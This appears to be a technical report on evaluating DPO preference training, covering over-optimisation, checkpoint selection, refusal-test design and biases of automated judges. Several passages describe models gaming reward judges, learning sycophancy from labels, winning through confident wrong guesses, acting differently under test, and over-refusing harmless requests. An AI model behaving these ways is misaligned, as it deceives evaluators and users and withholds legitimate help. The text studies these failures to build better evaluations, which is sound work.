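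The training metrics predicted answer quality poorly. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, they found no clear relationship. They report similar results for the loss.

The 1-billion-parameter model moved farthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant. The study doesn't show how today's much larger models would behave. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so small differences between checkpoints are unreliable. The overall rise and fall is better supported, because it appears in many runs and again in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on HH-RLHF. Adding a length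 penalty to the loss didn't remove the decline, so longer summaries alone can't explain it.

One cause is that preference pairs leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a dataset contains two pairs with the same prompt and answers, one labelled A over B and the other B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. A policy that gives A and B 50% each reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the remaining 98% to C, an answer that isn't in the data. Nearly every possible answer is also missing from a real dataset, and its probability depends on how the model generalises.

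### The tau2-bench study

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) reports a similar problem in a recent model that carries out tasks. The benchmark, tau2-bench, has 375 simulated customer-service tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking. A model talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools, for example to cancel a reservation. Its score depends mainly on whether it leaves the customer's records in the right state.

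Tang used Qwen3.5-9B with a planning aid that suggests which tool to call next. To build preference pairs, he found points where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions, and labelled the successful action as chosen. This gave 161 pairs. He then trained 16 DPO configurations with different values of $\beta$, learning rates and numbers of steps, and tested them on the full benchmark. He gives training metrics for three of them:

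| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Reward margin | Reward accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5e-6 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | best overall score |
| 0.20 | 5e-6 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 8e-6 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | severe decline in airline and retail |

The model with the widest margin and the highest accuracy did very badly on the airline and retail tasks. The first two configurations differ only by 50 training steps, and the extra steps widened the margin by over a third. The banking score was 0.058 before DPO, so the fall to 0.01 is a loss of about five of the 97 banking tasks. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found the sign of the chosen reward more informative than margin or accuracy.

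The decline happened long before the loss could have reached 3e-5. An average margin of 5.05 implies an average loss of at least 0.0064, which is more than 200 times 3e-5. If Tang's margins leave out $\beta$, the loss was even higher.

However, a positive chosen reward can't be a general test of quality, because in the Reddit experiments the win rate at first rose while the average chosen reward was negative and falling. A falling chosen reward is riskier in Tang's data, where the chosen answers are specific tool calls with few acceptable alternatives.

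It is less certain that the best configuration helped than that the worst one did harm. The best configuration raised the overall score from 0.338 to 0.355. In airline and retail, where Tang reports most of the gain, 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. If each changed task were equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Tang also chose this configuration from 16 candidates based on its score on the same tasks, which were also the source of the preference pairs.

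### Evidence that DPO improves answers

Current training pipelines use DPO because it has produced measured improvements. *Olmo 3* reports that further imitation of good answers had stopped helping its model. DPO on the pairs of strong and weak Qwen answers then made the model much better at maths and code than the supervised fine-tuned version it started from.

The developers also ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on 7-billion-parameter models with and without the DPO stage. The model without DPO didn't overtake the other on any evaluation, though it came close on some, such as the AIME 2025 maths competition. So pairs like these, which are probably easy to tell apart, can still improve a model.

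In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models on formal reasoning problems with checkable answers, DPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In one comparison with supervised fine-tuning, DPO raised the share of problems solved in all four attempts from 40.9% to 43.9%, while the share solved at least once in four attempts barely changed, from 71.5% to 71.8%. Among the 4-billion-parameter models, both versions could solve 7,213 problems, only the DPO version could solve another 25, and only the fine-tuned version could solve another 8.

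*Less Data, Better Alignment* repeated its training with four random seeds. DPO scored 54.9% on IFEval, compared with 52.7% for the base model and 52.3% after supervised fine-tuning. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.6 to 0.7 points, so this gain of about two points is unlikely to be due to one lucky run.

Other gains are small or absent. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares models with and without a DPO stage after supervised fine-tuning, using data written by different teams. On 150 prompts, one team's DPO model won 15 comparisons and lost 16, and the rest were ties or failures by both models. Another team's DPO model won 56 and lost 36. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found small, task-dependent gains over strong supervised fine-tuning in models the size of GPT-2.

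These improvements are consistent with the studies of over-optimisation, in which the win rate also rose before it fell. Developers who publish a DPO model have usually tried several settings and kept one that did well. The final training loss doesn't show whether a run stopped before or after its win rate peaked.

### Choosing a checkpoint and stopping early

The practical response is to choose between checkpoints by their answers. Quality peaked early in the Reddit runs, so some checkpoints should come from the first part of the first epoch, for example after 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the data. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts, which must not come from the training set, and a judge compares its answers with the starting model's.

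A win rate near 50% measured on 500 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the one with the highest measured win rate will score about 3.4 points above its true win rate on average. The selected checkpoint therefore needs a second measurement on new prompts.

The same approach works for settings such as $\beta$. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the training report on an open model family, varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size, and judged each DPO run by how much its average benchmark score differed from that of the supervised fine-tuned model. According to the report, scores are comparable only within a table because the checkpoints and test versions changed between experiments.

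Early stopping requires a rule for when to end the run. Zhang and Ranganath point out that stopping after one epoch, well before any sign of overfitting, can work better than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Chen and colleagues' results support this, since the win rate fell while the test loss was still improving. KL divergence is a warning sign that is easier to measure, because the developer can estimate it from sampled answers without a judge. If earlier runs on similar data got worse beyond a certain KL divergence, it makes sense to test the win rate of a new run as it approaches that value.

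The Reddit and HH-RLHF experiments suggest that a run that reaches a loss of 3e-5 on ordinary human labels passed its best checkpoint much earlier. If the developer saved earlier checkpoints, testing them takes far less compute than retraining.

### Fresh pairs from the current model

Early stopping limits the damage from training on a fixed dataset, while on-policy training changes the dataset by adding pairs sampled from the current model. The developer samples two or more answers to each prompt, has a judge or reward model label them, trains on the new pairs for a while, and samples again. In online DPO, this happens continuously during training.

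Fresh sampling lets training correct bad answers that have become more likely. If the policy starts to write misplaced slashes, they appear in the next set of answers, the judge rejects them, and training makes them less likely.

A low loss would also be harder to reach without memorisation, because both answers come from the same model and the policy can't rely on recognising which model wrote them. In some iterative methods, the reference model changes along with the data, which resets the loss to 0.693 each round.

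The preference pairs have to be regenerated as the model changes during training. The models in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment generated their own training answers only once, and their refusal rates still fell. Sampling again during training would have produced more answers that complied with unsafe requests, which the judge could have marked as rejected.

Fresh answers also don't guarantee that the optimisation will work. Zhang and Ranganath used reinforcement learning to maximise several forms of win rate directly, training Pythia 2.8B in 72 settings. Across these settings, training loss tracked the win rate on test prompts, as one would hope when the loss depends on judged samples. But the final win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. In one group of four runs that differed only in $\beta$, they were 69%, 42%, 49% and 69%, with no consistent trend. Zhang and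 Ranganath attribute such results to the difficulty of the optimisation and suggest running several random seeds.

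## What evaluation would support a claim of better alignment?

A developer who says that DPO has made a model better aligned could mean any of five things. Each needs its own evidence, because one can be true of a model while another is false.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits its training pairs | Loss and margins on every training pair, computed with the final weights | The model has memorised noisy labels |
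| It predicts new preferences | Loss and reward accuracy on held-out pairs | Vanroy's Dutch model had an accuracy of 99.5% and wrote slashes and asterisks |
| Judges prefer its answers | Win rate of newly sampled answers | Judges may prefer a confident mistake |
| It shows the intended behaviour in new situations | Direct tests, scored against a written definition | A model that refuses harmful requests may refuse harmless ones too |
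| It has not become worse elsewhere | Comparisons with the starting model on other abilities | Nobody tested the ability that declined |

A training loss of 3e-5 is evidence only for the first claim. People who call a model aligned usually mean that the fourth claim is true, provided the fifth is too, since a model could refuse every harmful request by refusing everything.

### An evaluation for a model trained to refuse

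Suppose a developer has used DPO to train a chat model to refuse harmful requests. The developer needs to evaluate the starting model too, because many models already refuse most such requests before DPO. The evaluation should also cover five runs that differ only in their random seed, with several checkpoints from each, including early ones. The developer chooses a checkpoint using one set of prompts and tests it on another.

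The test prompts shouldn't resemble any training prompts. There are four sets:

- 500 ordinary requests from users, for the win rate.
- 400 harmful requests. Half are of kinds that the training data covered, and half are new, for example in another language, framed as fiction or spread over several turns.
- 400 harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a Linux server or which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.
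- 1,000 problems in maths, coding and instruction following that a program can check.

Each model answers every prompt five times with the system prompt, temperature and length limit that users will get. A single answer can miss an occasional failure, and users can retry a refused request. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time has a 41% chance of complying at least once in five attempts.

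Before seeing any answers, the developer writes down what counts as a refusal. An apology followed by the requested instructions counts as compliance, and a string of random symbols counts as neither. People then label a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, to check the program or language model that labels the rest.

For the win rate, a language model compares answers from the trained model and the starting model, with model names hidden and every pair judged in both orders. Its instructions should cover conflicts between goals, such as whether a cautious answer beats a more useful one. *JudgeProfile* (2026) similarly recommends specifying which attributes a judge should prioritise and how it should resolve trade-offs. A second comparison model is also worth including. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the best policy against one comparison model need not be the best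 against another, unless preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The remaining tests are for side effects. A program can count answers that repeat a phrase many times or reach the length limit. The five answers to each prompt can also be used to measure diversity, for example by calculating their average similarity, which would rise if the model had begun to repeat a few stock replies.

Evaluating honesty would need different behavioural tests. The developer could mix questions that have known answers with questions the model can't answer, such as ones about invented people, and count correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of not knowing. A more honest model should give fewer wrong answers without giving many fewer correct ones. To test for flattery, the developer can ask the same question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user. The equivalent of over-refusal is saying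 "I don't know" to questions that the starting model answered correctly.

### How many prompts and training runs?

If the judge prefers the trained model on 275 of 500 independent prompts, the win rate is 55%. The 95% interval is

$$0.55\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{500}}=0.506\text{ to }0.594$$

This interval barely excludes 50%. Even if the true win rate is 55%, a test of this size has only about a 61% chance of giving an interval entirely above 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 prompts.

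Extra samples for the same prompt help less than extra prompts. Five comparisons on each of 500 prompts give 2,500 verdicts, but verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.4, the 2,500 verdicts give about as much information as 960 independent ones, and the 95% interval around a 55% win rate is 51.9% to 58.1%. Treating all 2,500 as independent would give an interval that is too narrow, 53.0% to 57.0%. Averaging the verdicts for each prompt and calculating the interval from the 500 averages avoids this mistake and also handles ties, which count as half a win.

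As with held-out accuracy, these intervals leave out differences between training runs. Suppose five seeds give win rates of 58%, 55%, 54%, 53% and 50%. The average is 54%, with a 95% interval of 50.4% to 57.6%. With only three seeds, at 58%, 54% and 50%, the average would be the same but the interval would run from 44% to 64%.

An evaluation needs a large sample to detect rare failures. If a model complies with none of 400 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 0.75%.

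Finding no significant difference is also not enough to show that a model has not become worse, because a small test rarely detects a difference. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning to its base model on 999 prompts. The trained model won 508 comparisons and the base model won 491, which the paper takes as a sign that general quality did not fall. The 95% interval for the win rate is about 47.8% to 54.0%, so a large decline is unlikely, but the test can't rule out a small one. The prompts also came from a single test set of long factual answers, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

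It is better to decide in advance how much decline is acceptable, then require the whole interval to stay within that limit. The thresholds below are examples, and a developer would set stricter ones where mistakes would do more harm.

| Test | Pass criterion, fixed before the final test |
|---|---|
| Refusal of new kinds of harmful request | Average over seeds at least 10 points above the starting model, with the 95% interval above zero |
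| Refusal of harmless requests | Upper end of the interval for the increase below 5 points |
| Win rate on ordinary requests | Lower end of the interval above 45%, or above 50% if the developer claims that judges prefer the answers |
| Checkable problems | Lower end of the interval for the change above −3 points |
| Repetition and cut-off answers | At most 0.5% of answers, in every run |
| Human check of the judge | Win rate from human raters meets the same limit as the judge's |

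The model passes only if it meets every criterion, so adding tests makes a false pass less likely. Adding tests has the opposite effect if the developer can report whichever one went well. With 20 independent tests of a model that hasn't changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level.

### How reliable is an automated judge?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges, including several released in 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert labels, the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 to 0.51. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 when two labels are equally common, and because the agreement figure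 leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

Human labels are also noisy. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of four families of open models, researchers labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The study kept the labels of two annotators, who agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, with ties allowed as a third option.

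A developer should compare the judge's win rate with the human raters' win rate, as well as measuring how often they agree. Suppose a judge prefers the trained model in 58% of 200 comparisons, human raters prefer it in 50%, and they agree on 80% of the pairs. In the 40 pairs where they disagree, the judge picks the trained model 28 times and the other model 12 times. These errors account for the trained model's entire lead, even though the agreement rate looks acceptable.

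**Position.** Awuni and colleagues' judges picked the first answer 78% of the time, and they named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed. A judge choosing at random would do this half the time, so a higher rate means position influenced many verdicts. These judges were compressed versions of older models. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the share of verdicts for one position differed from 50% by only 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the test in the same order doesn't expose the problem, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict each time. Judging both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties cancels a pure position effect, but it also discards any real preference on those pairs.

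Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation, at most about 0.01, between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers. But some judges strongly preferred longer answers in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which tested them on 50 pairs where one answer was a padded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one.

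All of Soumik's judges were also among the 21, so the difference must come from the test rather than the choice of models. In ordinary pairs, a longer answer may contain useful information or padding, and these effects can offset each other. Soumik's pairs isolate the padding, so they are more relevant to a DPO model whose answers have grown longer. One remedy is a length-controlled win rate, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes as removing the length term from a regression of the judge's preferences. A simpler check is to report the win rate separately for pairs of similar length.

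Soumik found an even stronger bias towards markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold text. When the content was the same, four of the five judges preferred the markdown version to plain prose by 40 to 76 points, and GPT-4o preferred it by 10. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small. A developer can check for the same bias by removing the formatting from both answers and running the judge again.

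A judge may favour answers from its own model family. This is hard to measure because the family's answers may really be better, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, which looks neutral, but the other three judges gave them only 42.1%. Across the four families, support from the related judge was 6.7 points higher than from the other judges, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

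Familiar wording may explain part of this family effect. The judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from its own family as to a token from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect. *Play Favorites* (2025) also reports self-bias and family bias in several judges, and controlling for length hardly changed the estimates. A Qwen judge is therefore a poor choice for a DPO model trained on answers that Qwen wrote, because training may have made the model's wording more like Qwen's.

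Hiding the models' names from the judge is necessary but may not be enough. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges of selected story constraints, which carry no writing style. Without labels, the models didn't favour their own selections. With labels, they gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Ordinary answers do have a style, so a judge related to the model that wrote them can still favour them without a label.

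### When the judge also labelled the training pairs

If GPT-4o labels the training pairs and later judges the trained model, a high win rate may only mean that the model has learned GPT-4o's preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each label pairs of answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and trained one Mistral 7B model with DPO on each set of labels. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two trained models.

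Let $a$ be a model's win rate according to the judge that labelled its training data, and $b$ its win rate according to the other judge. Li and colleagues' leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

averaged over the two models. For DPO it was 5.2%, which would correspond, for example, to win rates of 52.6% and 47.4%. If the two models were in fact equally good, the related judge would then add 2.6 points, about half the lead of a model with a 55% win rate. The effect was larger on Arena-Hard (7.7%) than on AlpacaEval 2 (2.7%).

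Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by the judge gave a much higher score, 23.6%. The score was 8.9% when the writer and judge were different models from the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and 2.8% when they were more distantly related. Li and colleagues also asked the judges to identify answers from the models they had helped to train. The judges did little better than chance, though a small classifier trained for the task was right 82% of the time. A judge can therefore favour a model's answers without being able to identify which model wrote them.

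Evaluation results are hard to interpret when the scores come from the same model that scored the training pairs. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) reports logical-consistency scores from the small model that scored its DPO training pairs, and lists this as a limitation. In a separate check, GPT-4o mini preferred the DPO model to its supervised fine-tuned version in 95% of comparisons. But it also preferred its own longer answers to the DPO model's in 95% of comparisons. The paper attributes the second result to length bias, though self-preference or a real difference in quality could also explain it.

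*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the training labels and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to judge the results. Using two models is better than using one for both tasks, but these two are related, so a judge from another developer would be more independent.

Even an independent judge can be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against one judge, and it learned to write answers that misled other judges too. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge on a creative-writing benchmark, gave it a win rate of around 90%. DPO on a fixed set of pairs optimises less directly against the judge, but repeated rounds of labelling and training could have a similar effect. People therefore need to read some of the winning answers, especially when the win rate is surprisingly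 high.

### A side effect that ordinary tests miss

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) found that preference training can reduce a model's ability to follow instructions that go against its trained preference. The study used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question had two options, neither of them wrong, that expressed opposite ends of one of six cultural-value scales, such as individualism versus collectivism.

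For DPO, they trained GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's service, with a separate model for each end of each scale. Each run used 219 questions with the options in both orders, which gives 438 preference pairs, and lasted three epochs. The chosen answer always expressed the same end of the scale. They then measured three things on questions outside the training set:

- The default is how often the model picks the trained end when nobody tells it which values to apply.
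- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction to answer from either end. It has to succeed in both directions.
- Recognition is the share on which it can identify the answer that matches a description of each end.

The paper multiplies the KL penalty by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull towards the starting model, the opposite of its effect in the DPO loss. The values passed to OpenAI's service were 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, which the paper reports as 0.5, 2, 5 and 20.

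At every setting, the models almost always picked the trained end by default. But steerability stayed above 80% with a DPO $\beta$ of 2 and fell below 25% with a $\beta$ of 0.05. Random guessing would score 25%, since the model has to get both directions right. Recognition declined similarly. This fits the earlier conversions, because the same reward margin requires a log-ratio gap 40 times as wide at a $\beta$ of 0.05 as at 2.

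Testing only the trained behaviour would have given all these models nearly the same score, so the refusal evaluation needs a similar check. For example, the developer could add a system prompt saying that the users are pharmacists, ask about dangerous drug interactions, and compare how often the trained and starting models give the information.

It is uncertain how much steerability a model would lose in normal use, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained on one-sided labels and ran each setting once per end of each scale. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the effect. After supervised fine-tuning, a Llama 3.1 model's steerability fell from 88% to 0.9% on multiple-choice questions. When the same model wrote its own answers and had to argue against its trained preference, its average score fell only from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. Dierking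 and colleagues didn't run this free-text test on the DPO models.

The loss of steerability may also be reversible. Training the fine-tuned Llama models to recognise which answer matches which value brought steerability back to 95%, while their default answers stayed at the trained end on 90% of questions.

### Can preferred answers still be misaligned?

As noted earlier, a model can raise its win rate by making confident mistakes. Suppose two models both answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one admits that it doesn't know, while the other guesses confidently and is wrong 20 times. Judges who can't check the facts prefer the guess in 80% of these cases and are evenly split on the other 70 questions. The guessing model then has a win rate of

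$$0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.8=0.59$$

On 500 prompts, the interval would be about 54.7% to 63.3%, so the less honest model would clearly win. More prompts would only narrow the interval. Checking the answers against known facts would reveal the 20 errors.

Training labels can cause the same problem. If labellers reward answers that agree with the user, DPO trains the model to agree, and testing it on held-out pairs from the same labellers will show that it has learned their preferences. A modest tendency in the labels can also become much stronger in the model. In Dierking and colleagues' RLHF experiments with the weakest KL penalty, the model picked the side favoured by most labels on 93% of new questions when the labels on 25% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 92% when all the labels agreed. By analogy, labellers who preferred flattery three times out of four could produce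 a model that flatters nearly every time. The experiments used cultural values, so this would need its own test.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Test prompts often have standard wording, an artificial scenario or no earlier conversation, and a model can learn to respond to those features without any intention to deceive. For example, if the harmful requests in the training data all look like benchmark questions, DPO may teach the model to refuse requests that look like benchmark questions.

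Evaluators can check whether benchmark results carry over to real use by writing each harmful request in two forms, once in the style of a benchmark and once as part of a realistic conversation. If the model refuses 96% of the first and 81% of the second, the benchmark overstates how well the model will behave. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, since the model might recognise both forms as tests.

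Conversations from real use are stronger evidence, but they are slow to collect. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, a random sample of 10,000 will have about ten. A classifier can find more, but it will miss unfamiliar kinds of request, which the trained model may also handle badly.
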